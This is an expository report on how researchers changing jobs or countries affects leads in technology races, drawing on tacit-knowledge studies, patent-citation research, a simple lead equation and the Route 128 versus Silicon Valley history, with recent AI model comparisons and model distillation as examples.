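# Researcher Mobility and the Size of Leads in Technology Races

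## What is a lead in a technology race, and what narrows it?

Researcher mobility is the movement of scientists and engineers between employers or countries, including to firms they found themselves. It matters especially in a technology race, in which several firms or countries pursue the same technical capability and each gains by having it before the others. The leader is the firm or country in front, a follower is one behind it that is trying to catch up, and the lead is the distance between the leader and a given follower. People who change jobs take know-how with them, so a follower that hires from the leader may narrow the lead without repeating all of the leader's work. A leader can also pull further ahead by recruiting the best people from its followers.

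### Time, performance and market share

Analysts measure leads in time, performance or market share, and these measures can give different results for the same rivals in the same year. In June 2026, for example, the Chinese company Z.ai released a language model called GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall capability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which the American company OpenAI had released in December 2025. Measured in time, the American lead was therefore about six months.

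The performance gap depended on the task. GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored 95 percent or more on three sets of competition mathematics problems. That is almost no gap, though tests on which every model scores near the maximum cannot show a large one. On a harder exercise, rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7 percent of the hidden checks, while Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, passed 80.1 percent.

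China, rather than the United States, leads in market share, at least among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026 and 723 million of American ones. Their count excludes closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, and the strongest American models are closed. Price explains some of the Chinese models' popularity. Fortune (2026) put the cost of V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about a twelfth of GPT-5.5's.

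Chipmaking has a similar mismatch. Intel and Samsung both had products with 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast the first such product from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the third quarter. Yet according to Counterpoint Research, TSMC held 75 percent of the market for making chips to other companies' designs in that third quarter, and Samsung held 6.4 percent. Counterpoint adds that Samsung still had to raise its yield, the share of chips that work, to win orders for advanced chips.

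In this report, "lead" on its own means months of progress, since months are the unit that carries over most easily from chips to rockets to language models. Let A(t) be the leader's capability at date t and B(t) the follower's. The lead in time is the number L for which A(t − L) = B(t), meaning that the leader was where the follower is now L months ago. The lead in performance is A(t) − B(t), which equals the leader's gain over the last L months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that merges many tests into one capability index, reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points. If the leader speeds up, a follower that stays exactly four months behind falls further behind in performance.

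Any figure in months also depends on who measured it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI, using a software test it had kept private, found it well below the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI found that the overall American lead over China has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

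These leads are short by older industrial standards. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed research executives in about 130 lines of American manufacturing and asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to affect the market. The usual answer was one to three years for a major innovation and six to twelve months for a typical unpatented one.

### How a follower catches up

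Followers usually spend less than the leader did. The executives most often put the cost of duplicating a major unpatented product at 51 to 75 percent of what the innovator had spent on research and development. Economists call this saving a spillover, meaning a benefit that one organisation gets from another's research without paying its full cost. Spillovers occur through several channels, none of which transfers all of the leader's knowledge.

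A follower's own research can produce anything the leader has, and things the leader lacks, but it is the slowest and most expensive way to narrow the lead. It is also the only real way to overtake the leader. Epoch AI argues that for AI companies with little computing power, copying a rival's innovations or training on its outputs mainly helps them catch up, while better algorithms and data of their own might let them overtake. Research also builds absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge.

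Publications and patents contain what their authors chose to write down or what the patent office required. They rarely include failed attempts or the small adjustments that make a method work.

Taking a product apart, or reverse engineering it, shows what the leader built but reveals much less about how they built it, especially when the product is complex. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) contrasts Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, with present-day China, which has struggled to match American jet fighters. Gilli and Gilli conclude that imitating advanced weapons no longer saves time or money.

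Buyers of equipment get the know-how its maker built into it, but not the skill of running it well, and the seller's government can cut off the supply. In AI the crucial equipment is computing hardware, which companies rent as well as buy. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

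Espionage can deliver the leader's designs, documents and samples, but not the competence to use them. How much this limits a thief is disputed, and the best measurement suggests that stolen information can be valuable. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied what East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without this information the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, which was largest in sectors already close to the West German frontier. This last finding somewhat reduces the disagreement with Gilli and Gilli, because secrets seem to help most where the thief could nearly have done the work alone, and most states are far from being able to build a modern fighter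 alone.

Distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the newest channel. It transfers some of the stronger model's behaviour, but not the model itself or the methods and machinery that produced it. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the distiller does not break into the developer's systems to download anything. Distillation can still happen on a large scale. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, presents distillation partly as a way to offset American limits on chips, so one channel can substitute for another.

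How much a follower gains from distillation depends on what it can see. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model solved under 1 percent of a set of school-level mathematics problems before training and 3.4 percent after training on questions and final answers. After training on the written-out reasoning of leading commercial models, it solved 52 to 55 percent. On harder problems the reasoning helped far less, with the model solving 12 to 16 percent, against 11 percent after training on answers alone. Results from a very small model are weak evidence of what a large laboratory would gain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation can help followers catch up considerably faster, but calls the actual impact of the operations Anthropic described very mixed.

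The remaining way to narrow a lead is learning by hiring, which means gaining a rival's technical know-how by employing people who worked there. It is especially useful for gaining tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and often cannot. A recruit cannot bring the old employer's equipment, data or colleagues, and cannot lawfully bring its secrets.

Levin and colleagues asked executives to rate how effective most of the older channels were for learning about a rival's technology, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

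| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patent disclosures | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

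Hiring's average score here is middling, but its scores varied more across industries than those of the other six channels. When the researchers grouped the industries by how they learned about new processes, hiring ranked first in a group of 43 industries, with a mean of 5.1, and last in a group of 19, with 2.4. These ratings are opinions from manufacturers in the 1980s, but they suggest that no single figure can show what a departing engineer is worth.

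### How people move

Researcher mobility takes several forms. In the simplest, a researcher resigns and joins another firm. In a spin-off, people leave a firm to start a competing one, and take their knowledge with them. Sometimes an employer hires a whole team, which keeps the division of labour and habits of working together that a researcher hired alone would have to leave behind.

Researchers also move across borders, either emigrating to settle in another country or returning home after training or working abroad. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) studied inventors who moved between countries and found that the new country gained knowledge beyond what the hiring firm received. The firm that lost the inventor also began to receive more knowledge from the inventor's new country. A leading country that loses a researcher to a follower can therefore still gain some knowledge from the move, even when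 the follower gains more.

The effect of a move also depends on whether the lead is between companies or countries. An engineer who moves from one Californian laboratory to another may eliminate the first company's lead over the second without changing the American lead over China. The move may even increase the American lead if the second laboratory makes better use of what the engineer knows.

### What slows them down

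Employers and governments have a range of tools for keeping people, or at least their knowledge, in place.

| Tool | Who applies it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Courts, usually at the owner's request | Taking or using valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret |
| Confidentiality agreement | Employer, by contract | Disclosing the employer's private information, during the job and after it |
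| Noncompete | Employer, by contract | Joining or founding a competitor for a time after leaving |
| Paid notice period | Employer, by contract | Starting the next job until the notice runs out; the salary continues, often with no access to current work |
| No-poach pact | Two or more employers, by agreement | Recruiting one another's staff |
| Security clearance | Government | Seeing classified work without vetting and a continuing duty of secrecy |
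| Deemed-export rule | Government | Releasing controlled technology, without a licence, to a foreign person inside the country, which the law treats as an export |
| Exit ban | Government | Leaving the country |

Trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements let people change employers but restrict what they can pass on. A court can order the return of a stolen file, but separating a secret from the general skill of the person who worked with it is harder. Noncompetes avoid that problem by barring the move itself, which makes them less targeted but easier to police.

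The force of a noncompete depends on how readily local courts uphold it. Evan Starr, who reviewed the research on noncompetes, reports that as of July 2023 California, Oklahoma, North Dakota and Minnesota refused to enforce them, while every other state enforced those its courts found reasonable. California's rule dates from 1872, yet in one survey 29.3 percent of firms based there put noncompetes in all their workers' contracts, and workers who wrongly believe that a clause binds them may stay in their jobs anyway. Firms also tend to combine noncompetes with confidentiality agreements and promises not to recruit former colleagues or approach former clients, so it is hard to isolate the clause's effect by comparing workers with and without it. Changes in state law offer a cleaner test of how workers' freedom to leave affects innovation.

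The government tools reach further, because an exit ban or a clearance rule can hold a researcher who isn't bound by a contract. None of these restrictions, private or public, closes the other channels. A follower that cannot hire can still read, buy, distil and do its own research. A leader that makes it difficult to leave may also find it harder to recruit. The question is therefore when movement narrows a lead, when it widens one, and how restrictions on movement by firms or states would affect the lead and the race.

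## What does a hired researcher bring that a rival cannot read or copy?

A hired researcher brings tacit knowledge, which a rival cannot get from papers, patents or the product itself. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most riders could not explain how they do it, so they teach children by letting them try. Laboratory work depends on similar skills. How much a rival gains by hiring therefore depends partly on how much of the technology its makers have never managed to write down.

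### The TEA laser

The classic evidence is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure (TEA) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The device was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

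Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, some with preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who went to work there for a time.

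It mattered who the contact was. Two attempts failed when the contact had all the details but had never built the laser. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. Even the successful builders did not fully understand what made their own lasers work. One laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, a detail people then thought unimportant, and a Canadian scientist spotted this only because of his previous experience.

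Only four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved a long stay by a student, visiting fellow or other researcher. A follower can therefore gain tacit knowledge without hiring anyone, as long as the people who have it are willing to help. But hosts who saw their visitors as competitors often answered questions without volunteering anything, so visitors had to know what to ask. A new employee has good reason to volunteer what the employer wouldn't know to ask about.

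Collins warned that he had picked a field that suited his argument, since it was new and experimental. But Collins (2001) also found that missing tacit knowledge helped explain why Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire.

### Nuclear weapons

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Their chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) argues that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb. If design and production stopped for about two generations, the people with the tacit knowledge would die without passing it on. Their successors would still have the physics textbooks and the diagrams, but they would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it. In a shorter version, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number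 of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen. These designers insisted that they still needed human judgement, even with simulation programs of up to a million lines.

The Soviet atomic bomb offers suggestive but mixed evidence that a rival needs know-how that documents leave out. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. However, they also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so we cannot tell how much the missing know-how delayed them.

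Britain's experience shows that hiring, like copying, has limits. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain also took longer to build one than the original project had. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, had needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The few scientists who returned to Britain could bring back only part of what the staff had learned.

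MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a later builder of nuclear weapons has some advantages. It can learn from earlier programmes how hard the task is, borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and perhaps find a simpler route to a crude weapon.

### What moves with a person

A recruit can most easily pass on a working recipe, meaning the settings, materials and order of steps that make a method succeed. Some recipes are tacit only because nobody has bothered to write them down. One design of TEA laser needed specially curved electrodes, and the laboratory that supplied the equations gave the impression that the curves had to be very precise. One British group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had already made working ones by filing them roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins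 estimated that the first group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the other British laboratory.

A recruit also knows which approaches failed. Suppose a follower has ten possible approaches to a problem, exactly one works, and each takes three months to test. If the follower tests them one at a time in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average, or 16.5 months. If a recruit knows that six of the ten are dead ends, the average falls to 2.5 tests, or 7.5 months. The follower saves nine months even though the recruit has not revealed the answer and may not know it. A richer follower could test all ten at once, and then the recruit would save it money rather than time.

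A recruit can pass on knowledge of what failed without handing over a document. They may simply never propose the approaches that turned out to be dead ends, or may look doubtful when a colleague does. That makes the transfer hard to detect and harder to prevent. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 remark that legal property rights are only a partial barrier to the spread of information through job moves, because an item of information is so hard to define sharply. A recruit's beliefs about what fails can also be wrong. The Canadians built the first TEA laser despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not work, and a recruit who believed those assurances would have steered a follower away from it.

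Judgement about what to try next is more general, because it applies to problems that the old employer never faced. The weapons designers said their programs could not replace this judgement.

Finally, a recruit brings contacts. Nearly all the links between the laser laboratories grew out of earlier exchanges, friendships or shared training, and one began because a scientist had been best man at a wedding. Such ties can outlast a move. Prato (2025) studied inventors who moved between Europe and the United States and found that the collaborators they left behind patented 16 percent more per year after the move. Contacts can therefore return some knowledge to the place that lost the researcher, as Oettl and Agrawal also found.

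### Tracing know-how through patents

Economists can use patents to look for these transfers on a large scale. A patent lists its inventors and usually the firm that owns it, so an inventor who appears first on one firm's patents and later on another's has probably changed jobs. Patents also cite earlier patents, which suggests that the new invention built on the earlier ones.

Almeida and Kogut (1999) used citations of important semiconductor patents to test whether knowledge about chips stays near where it originated. They compared the locations of patents that cited these inventions with the locations of similar patents that did not, and traced how the inventors moved between firms. Knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley. In those regions, engineers often moved between local firms but seldom left the area. We would expect this pattern if engineers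 spread knowledge by changing jobs, though nearby firms also share suppliers, customers and gossip.

Following individual engineers gives a more direct test. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, looked for people who had patented for American chip firms and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. They found 78 probable matches by name and kept 28 after removing the doubtful ones. After moving, these engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations. The researchers matched each cited patent with a control patent from the same technology class with nearly the same application date. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's former employer significantly more often than the controls did. They also came from the former region somewhat more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

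The same researchers then asked when hiring teaches the new employer most. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, analysed the patents of engineers who moved from American to non-American firms. Knowledge was more likely to transfer under three conditions:

- the hiring firm was less path dependent, meaning less tied to building on its own earlier work;
- the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew;
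- the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies.

Moves between countries transferred knowledge about as well as moves within a country, which suggests that a national border does little to reduce what a recruit can pass on. The results also suggest that a follower gains most from a recruit in an area it is just entering.

Firms tend to hire people whose work already interests them, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect in studies of this kind. Singh and Agrawal found that hiring firms cited their future recruits' patents more than similar patents even before the move, so they compared the change in citations after the move with the change for the similar patents. The hiring firm's citations of a recruit's earlier patents still rose by about 202 percent, but only from 0.014 a year for each patent to about 0.04.

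Almost half of that increase came from recruits continuing to build on their own ideas. Singh and Agrawal attribute only a third of it to inventors at the firm who were neither recruits nor their collaborators. The recruits' share did not fall quickly as colleagues learned. Much of what economists call learning by hiring is therefore one person continuing their own work at a new firm, which may lose that benefit if the person leaves.

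Citations are an imperfect measure of what a hired researcher brings. Patent examiners add many of them, and applicants add others to avoid lawsuits or clarify their claims. In large samples, citations still correlate fairly well with real flows of knowledge, according to Singh and Agrawal. But they miss know-how that nobody wrote down, such as an engineer's sense of which approaches are dead ends. Engineers who never patent, or who patent for only one employer, also don't appear in the data as movers. Collins argued in 1974 that citations record only articulated knowledge, and his fieldwork supports this. When he searched for papers citing the original laser articles, he found only one of the seven British laboratories he had studied.

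Firms' choice of whom to hire makes mobility look more important in citation data than it is, while the tacit knowledge that citations miss makes it look less important. Citation counts also can't be converted into months of lead. One alternative is to measure output. *The effect of Learning by Hiring on Productivity* (2012) used Danish employment records from 1995 to 2005 to study whether hiring technicians and highly educated workers made firms more productive. This approach can pick up the effect of unpatented know-how, but it doesn't show what the recruits knew.

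### Why a recruit may bring less than expected

The hiring firm needs absorptive capacity, which here means enough general competence in the field to follow a recruit's work, judge their advice and put it into practice. Given that competence, the firm learns most from a recruit whose speciality it lacks. Colleagues also have to work with the recruit. Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro (2016), in *Learning by Hiring*, studied 94 American chemical engineering departments and found that those with more internal collaboration gained more from new hires.

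Some skill belongs to a team rather than to any one member. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to follow inventors whose co-inventor had died prematurely. Eight years later, the survivors earned about 4 percent less than comparable inventors, and their citation-weighted patent output was about 15 percent lower. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams. Inventors do not choose when a colleague dies, so this is better evidence than a comparison of people who chose to change jobs. A researcher who leaves such a team may suffer a similar loss.

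In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg and colleagues found that star Wall Street stock analysts who changed firms performed worse immediately and for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved alone or joined a less capable firm. Analysts who brought teammates or moved to a more capable firm showed no significant drop. If the pattern holds in research, a follower that hires one star from the leader gains less than the leader loses, while a leader that hires from its followers gets the star's full ability. AI may have a similar constraint, since Wang, Feng and Sun found in *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) that AI workers hired from some kinds of firm brought little benefit.

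Know-how also loses value over time. Within a few years of the first TEA laser, a journal had published an unusually detailed guide to building one, with scale drawings and part numbers, and companies were selling finished lasers. One British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. By then, knowing how to build a basic TEA laser was worth much less than in 1970. In a fast-moving field, a follower that is six months behind may work out a method itself while its recruit serves six months' notice away from current work. The recruit's judgement should keep its value for longer, because it does not depend on any one method.

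## How can the effect of mobility on a lead be calculated?

A recruit's know-how shortens a lead only if the follower absorbs it faster than the leader advances. Calculating the effect in months requires a model of how followers catch up. Nelson and Phelps (1966) proposed a simple one in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* to explain why better-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner. In their model, the technology people use improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the best technology known.

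In a race, the best technology known is roughly what the leader has. If A is the leader's capability and B the follower's, the model becomes

dB/dt = c(A − B)

where c is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month. Nelson and Phelps let c rise with education, much as absorptive capacity does for a firm, and let the frontier grow at a constant rate g. A follower far behind has a lot to copy, so it grows faster than the leader. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, and the follower slows until both grow at the same rate. The gap then stays constant at (A − B)/B = g/c. If the leader improves by 1 percent a month and the follower closes 5 percent of the gap a month, the leader stays 20 percent ahead, which is about 18 months.

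Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple". For a technology race, the main problems are that the follower does no research of its own and that the leader always grows at the same rate, whatever the follower does.

### The lead equation

The follower's own research is easy to add. Let G be the lead in months, p the leader's pace and s the pace of the follower's own research. A pace of 1 is normal, meaning one month of progress per month. Let λ be the share of the lead that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Then

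dG/dt = p − s − λG

The lead grows when the leader's research outpaces the follower's, and it shrinks as the follower learns. It stops changing when it reaches (p − s)/λ. The effect of researcher mobility can be isolated by splitting λ into λm, the part that comes from people who move, and λo, the part from all other channels, such as publications, reverse engineering and distillation.

Suppose that p = 1, s = 0.7, λm = 0.02 and λo = 0.03, numbers invented for illustration. The lead settles at 0.3/0.05, or 6 months. At that point the leader makes one month of progress each month. The follower does too, with 0.7 months from its own research, 0.12 from movers and 0.18 from the other channels. If all movement stops, λ falls to 0.03 and the lead settles at 10 months.

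That increase depends only on the share of learning that comes through movers. Ending movement multiplies the settled lead by λ/λo, whatever the values of p and s. Movers supply 40 percent of the learning in the example. If they supplied 10 percent, ending movement would lengthen the lead from 6 months to only 6.7. An estimate of that share would therefore be more useful than a count of movers.

The lead also changes slowly. It takes ln 2/λ months to move halfway to its new level, which is about 23 months when λ is 0.03. In the example, the lead is 7.2 months one year after movement stops and about 8 months after two years, compared with an eventual 10. A study that measured the effect after one year would therefore find less than a third of the full effect. The lead would adjust faster if movement resumed once it had reached 10 months, because λ would return to 0.05 and half the change would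 take about 14 months.

The equation also assumes that a follower can always absorb the same share of the lead, however far behind it is. This is doubtful, because Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany gained most from stolen secrets in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier. If the follower in the example could absorb at most 0.25 months of progress a month, less than the 0.3 it needs, the lead would grow without limit.

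As long as p is greater than s, a higher λ shrinks the lead but never eliminates it. If s is greater than p, the follower eventually overtakes and G becomes negative. The term λG, which described the follower learning from the leader, then describes the old leader learning from the new one at the same rate. The formula fails because there is no reason to expect the two rates to match. The calculation has to start again with the roles reversed and new values for p, s and λ.

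### How movement can widen a lead

Movement also changes p and s. A recruit who brings a working recipe adds to λm, but one with good judgement about what to try next speeds up the follower's own research, which raises s. When the leader hires from the follower, p may rise and s may fall. The table shows the same example with invented changes of this kind.

| Situation | p | s | λ | Lead settles at |
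|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 6 months |
| No movement | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 10 months |
| Recruits speed up the follower's own research | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4 months |
| Leader speeds up by hiring from elsewhere | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 8 months |
| Leader speeds up by hiring from the follower, which slows down | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 10 months |

In the last row, the flow of talent to the leader exactly cancels the effect of the know-how that movers bring to the follower, and the lead is as long as it would be with no movement at all. Any stronger flow to the leader would make movement widen the lead overall. Fairly small changes in pace are enough because the lead depends on the difference between p and s. Raising p by a tenth raises that difference by a third. (G counts months of progress at the normal pace. A leader working at a pace of 1.1 covers 8 such months in about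 7.3 months on the calendar.)

Losing people can also slow the leader. In *Born Different*, Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025) traced inventors through American patents granted between 1976 and 2006. They compared firms whose inventors left to start spin-offs with firms whose inventors left for established companies, and found that the spin-offs temporarily reduced the parent firm's innovation. In the model they fitted to these data, the parent's innovation falls by roughly 13 percentage points when the inventor leaves and recovers over about five years. Because both groups of firms lost an inventor, the evidence shows only the extra harm from a spin-off.

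Patents don't directly measure months of progress, so the following estimate of how much a temporary setback could matter is rough. If p dropped from 1 to 0.87 in the baseline example and recovered steadily over five years, the lead would shrink from 6 months to about 4.6 months after a little over two years, then slowly grow back. The follower would gain those months without learning anything new. A leader with thousands of researchers would presumably lose far less from one departure.

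### When firms respond to being copied

So far p and s have stayed the same when λ changed, but a firm that expects rivals to copy its work may do less research. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, modeled industries in which two firms each choose how much research to do and technology advances in steps. More research brings a firm's next step sooner on average, at a cost that rises with the square of the effort. The follower can also gain a step without doing any research, by copying the leader. This happens at an average rate of h per period, so h corresponds to λ.

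The model limits the lead to one step. If the leader advanced again, the follower would automatically learn the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore has nothing to gain from research and stops doing it until the follower catches up. Real leaders continue their research, so the model is more useful for studying firms that are level or nearly level.

Easier copying helps a follower catch up sooner, but it also discourages research by firms that are already level, because any lead they win will be shorter. If the leader earns profit π and competition leaves level firms with none, each level firm's research rate is √(h² + 2π) − h, which falls as h, the ease of copying, rises.

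If π is half of the industry's revenue, raising h from 0 to 0.5 cuts each level firm's research rate from 1 to 0.62, and one firm is ahead 65 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. The best technology in the industry still improves faster, by 0.43 steps per period instead of 0.34, because the firms spend more time level and only level firms advance it. If level firms collude on prices as fully as the model allows, however, raising h from 0.5 to 1 slows this improvement from 0.38 steps per period to 0.33. In this model, easier copying always shortens the average lead, but it can speed up or slow down improvement in the best technology.

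Aghion and colleagues found support for their predictions about price competition in the patents and accounts of 311 British firms from 1973 to 1994. They had no direct measure of copying, so the effect of h remains a theoretical result.

Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, used a model of competing firms to explain why fewer new firms enter American markets and why large ones hold a growing share of sales. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, they set the model to resemble the economy of 1980 and then changed corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of entry, and the diffusion of knowledge from leading firms to followers. Weaker diffusion explained at least half of each trend they considered and more than 70 percent of most of them. The other three factors rarely explained more than 10 percent.

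In their account, weaker diffusion lengthens the leaders' advantage, which discourages followers from trying to catch up. Leaders that no longer feel threatened then slow down too. The lead equation can show how these responses change a lead. Cutting λ from 0.05 to 0.03 lengthens the baseline lead from 6 months to 10. If the follower is discouraged and s falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the lead grows to about 13 months. If the leader then slows down and p falls from 1 to 0.9, the lead returns to 10 months. This is the same lead as if neither firm had responded, so its length doesn't reveal that both firms now make progress a tenth more slowly.

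Akcigit and Ates inferred the decline in diffusion from how well it fits the trends, so the apparent decline could reflect something their model leaves out. Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco (2023), in *Mind the Knowledge Gap!*, reproduced most of the same trends with a differently designed simulation, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one set of equations. But neither model isolates the movement of workers. Akcigit and Ates think the likely cause is patenting, since the largest 1 percent of firms produced 35 percent of patents in 1980 and 60 percent by the 2010s. Their findings therefore concern λ as a whole and don't show how much of it is λm.

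### Regions that enforce noncompetes

Franco and Mitchell (2008), in *Covenants not to Compete, Labor Mobility, and Industry Dynamics*, modelled movement between employers directly and compared regions rather than firms. They wanted to explain why technology companies along Route 128, near Boston, flourished in the 1950s and 1960s but lost ground to Silicon Valley in the 1970s and 1980s. Legal scholars had already blamed the decline on noncompetes, which Massachusetts enforced and California did not. Franco and Mitchell's model can also explain Route 128's early success.

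In the model described in Xconomy's *Non-Competes Could Explain Rise and Fall of Boston’s Route 128*, noncompetes at first encourage young companies to develop ideas and keep workers in place long enough for those ideas to become established. Once the industry has matured, they prevent workers from using what they have learned to start new companies. A region that lets workers leave then produces more spin-offs and overtakes one that enforces noncompetes.

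Most of this happens through p and s in the lead equation, since engineers who change jobs within one region bring nothing from the other. If Massachusetts is the leader, noncompetes raise p at first. Later, spin-offs raise s above p, and California overtakes Massachusetts. The equation then has to start again with California as the leader.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. Wickelgren (2015), in *A Novel Justification for Legal Restrictions on Non-Compete Clauses*, points out that Franco and Mitchell rule out long-term contracts, so a firm does not have to compensate workers for a noncompete with higher wages. They also leave out the firm's investment in its workers, and so omit one of the main arguments for noncompetes, that firms are more willing to train workers who cannot leave for a rival. The first assumption understates what noncompetes cost employers and the second omits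 a benefit, and it is hard to know which matters more.

Bijan Sabet, a Boston investor who opposed noncompetes, told Xconomy that he did not believe the finding, and cited California's success without them. That success fits the model, in which the region with fewer restrictions also wins in the end. Evidence against the model would have to come from the early years of an industry. Even a good match with Route 128 would show only that noncompetes could have produced its rise and fall, since the two regions differed in many other ways.

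Baslandze and Vardishvili estimated the trade-off for the whole American economy. In their model, spin-offs generate 37 percent of productivity growth, although there are nearly three times as many ordinary new firms. A spin-off is also more likely to be highly innovative if its parent has a large technological lead. Ending noncompetes would raise economic growth by 0.10 percentage points if enforcement starts at the American average, and by up to 0.28 points if it starts at the level of the strictest jurisdictions. Removing the harm that spin-offs do to their parents, if that were possible, would add 0.22 points. The economy gains from free movement in this model even though the firms that lose inventors do not, so a policy that raises a country's growth can still shorten the lead of its best company.

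## What happens to innovation when people can change jobs freely?

Models can show how free movement might raise growth, but testing whether it does requires real cases. The most famous is the contest between Silicon Valley and Boston's Route 128, which Franco and Mitchell modelled. Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) reports that Route 128 had about three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley in 1965, but that by 1975 Silicon Valley had about 15 percent more. In semiconductors and electronic components, Silicon Valley was ahead by 1970.

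| Year | Semiconductor and component jobs, Silicon Valley | Semiconductor and component jobs, Route 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 10,000 | 27,500 |
| 1970 | 28,500 | 19,500 |
| 1980 | 64,000 | 19,000 |

### Culture or law?

Saxenian (1996), in *Inside-Out*, traces the reversal to how firms in the two regions dealt with one another. Silicon Valley's companies specialised, bought what they needed from other specialists and exchanged information even with competitors. Engineers moved between them so often that staff turnover at the region's electronics firms averaged more than 35 percent a year in the 1970s. Boston's big computer makers preferred to make most things themselves, kept their work secret and expected people to stay. This approach worked well while technology changed slowly, but it left them with outdated products when the market shifted in the 1980s. Saxenian also rejects simpler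 explanations based on costs or military spending, since land and labour cost more in Silicon Valley, and Boston's electronics industry began to decline in 1984, when its military contracts were still growing.

One of Saxenian's examples is a company that lost its lead within a few years. In 1980 the Boston company Apollo introduced the engineering workstation, a powerful computer for technical work. Sun started up in Silicon Valley two years later. The two companies were about even in the mid-1980s, Sun pulled ahead in 1987, and by 1989 Apollo had dropped to fourth place in the industry. Saxenian's explanation is that Apollo had designed its own processor and an operating system that made its machines incompatible with everyone else's, while Sun used a standard operating system and published its specifications. This explanation does not depend on Sun hiring Apollo's engineers.

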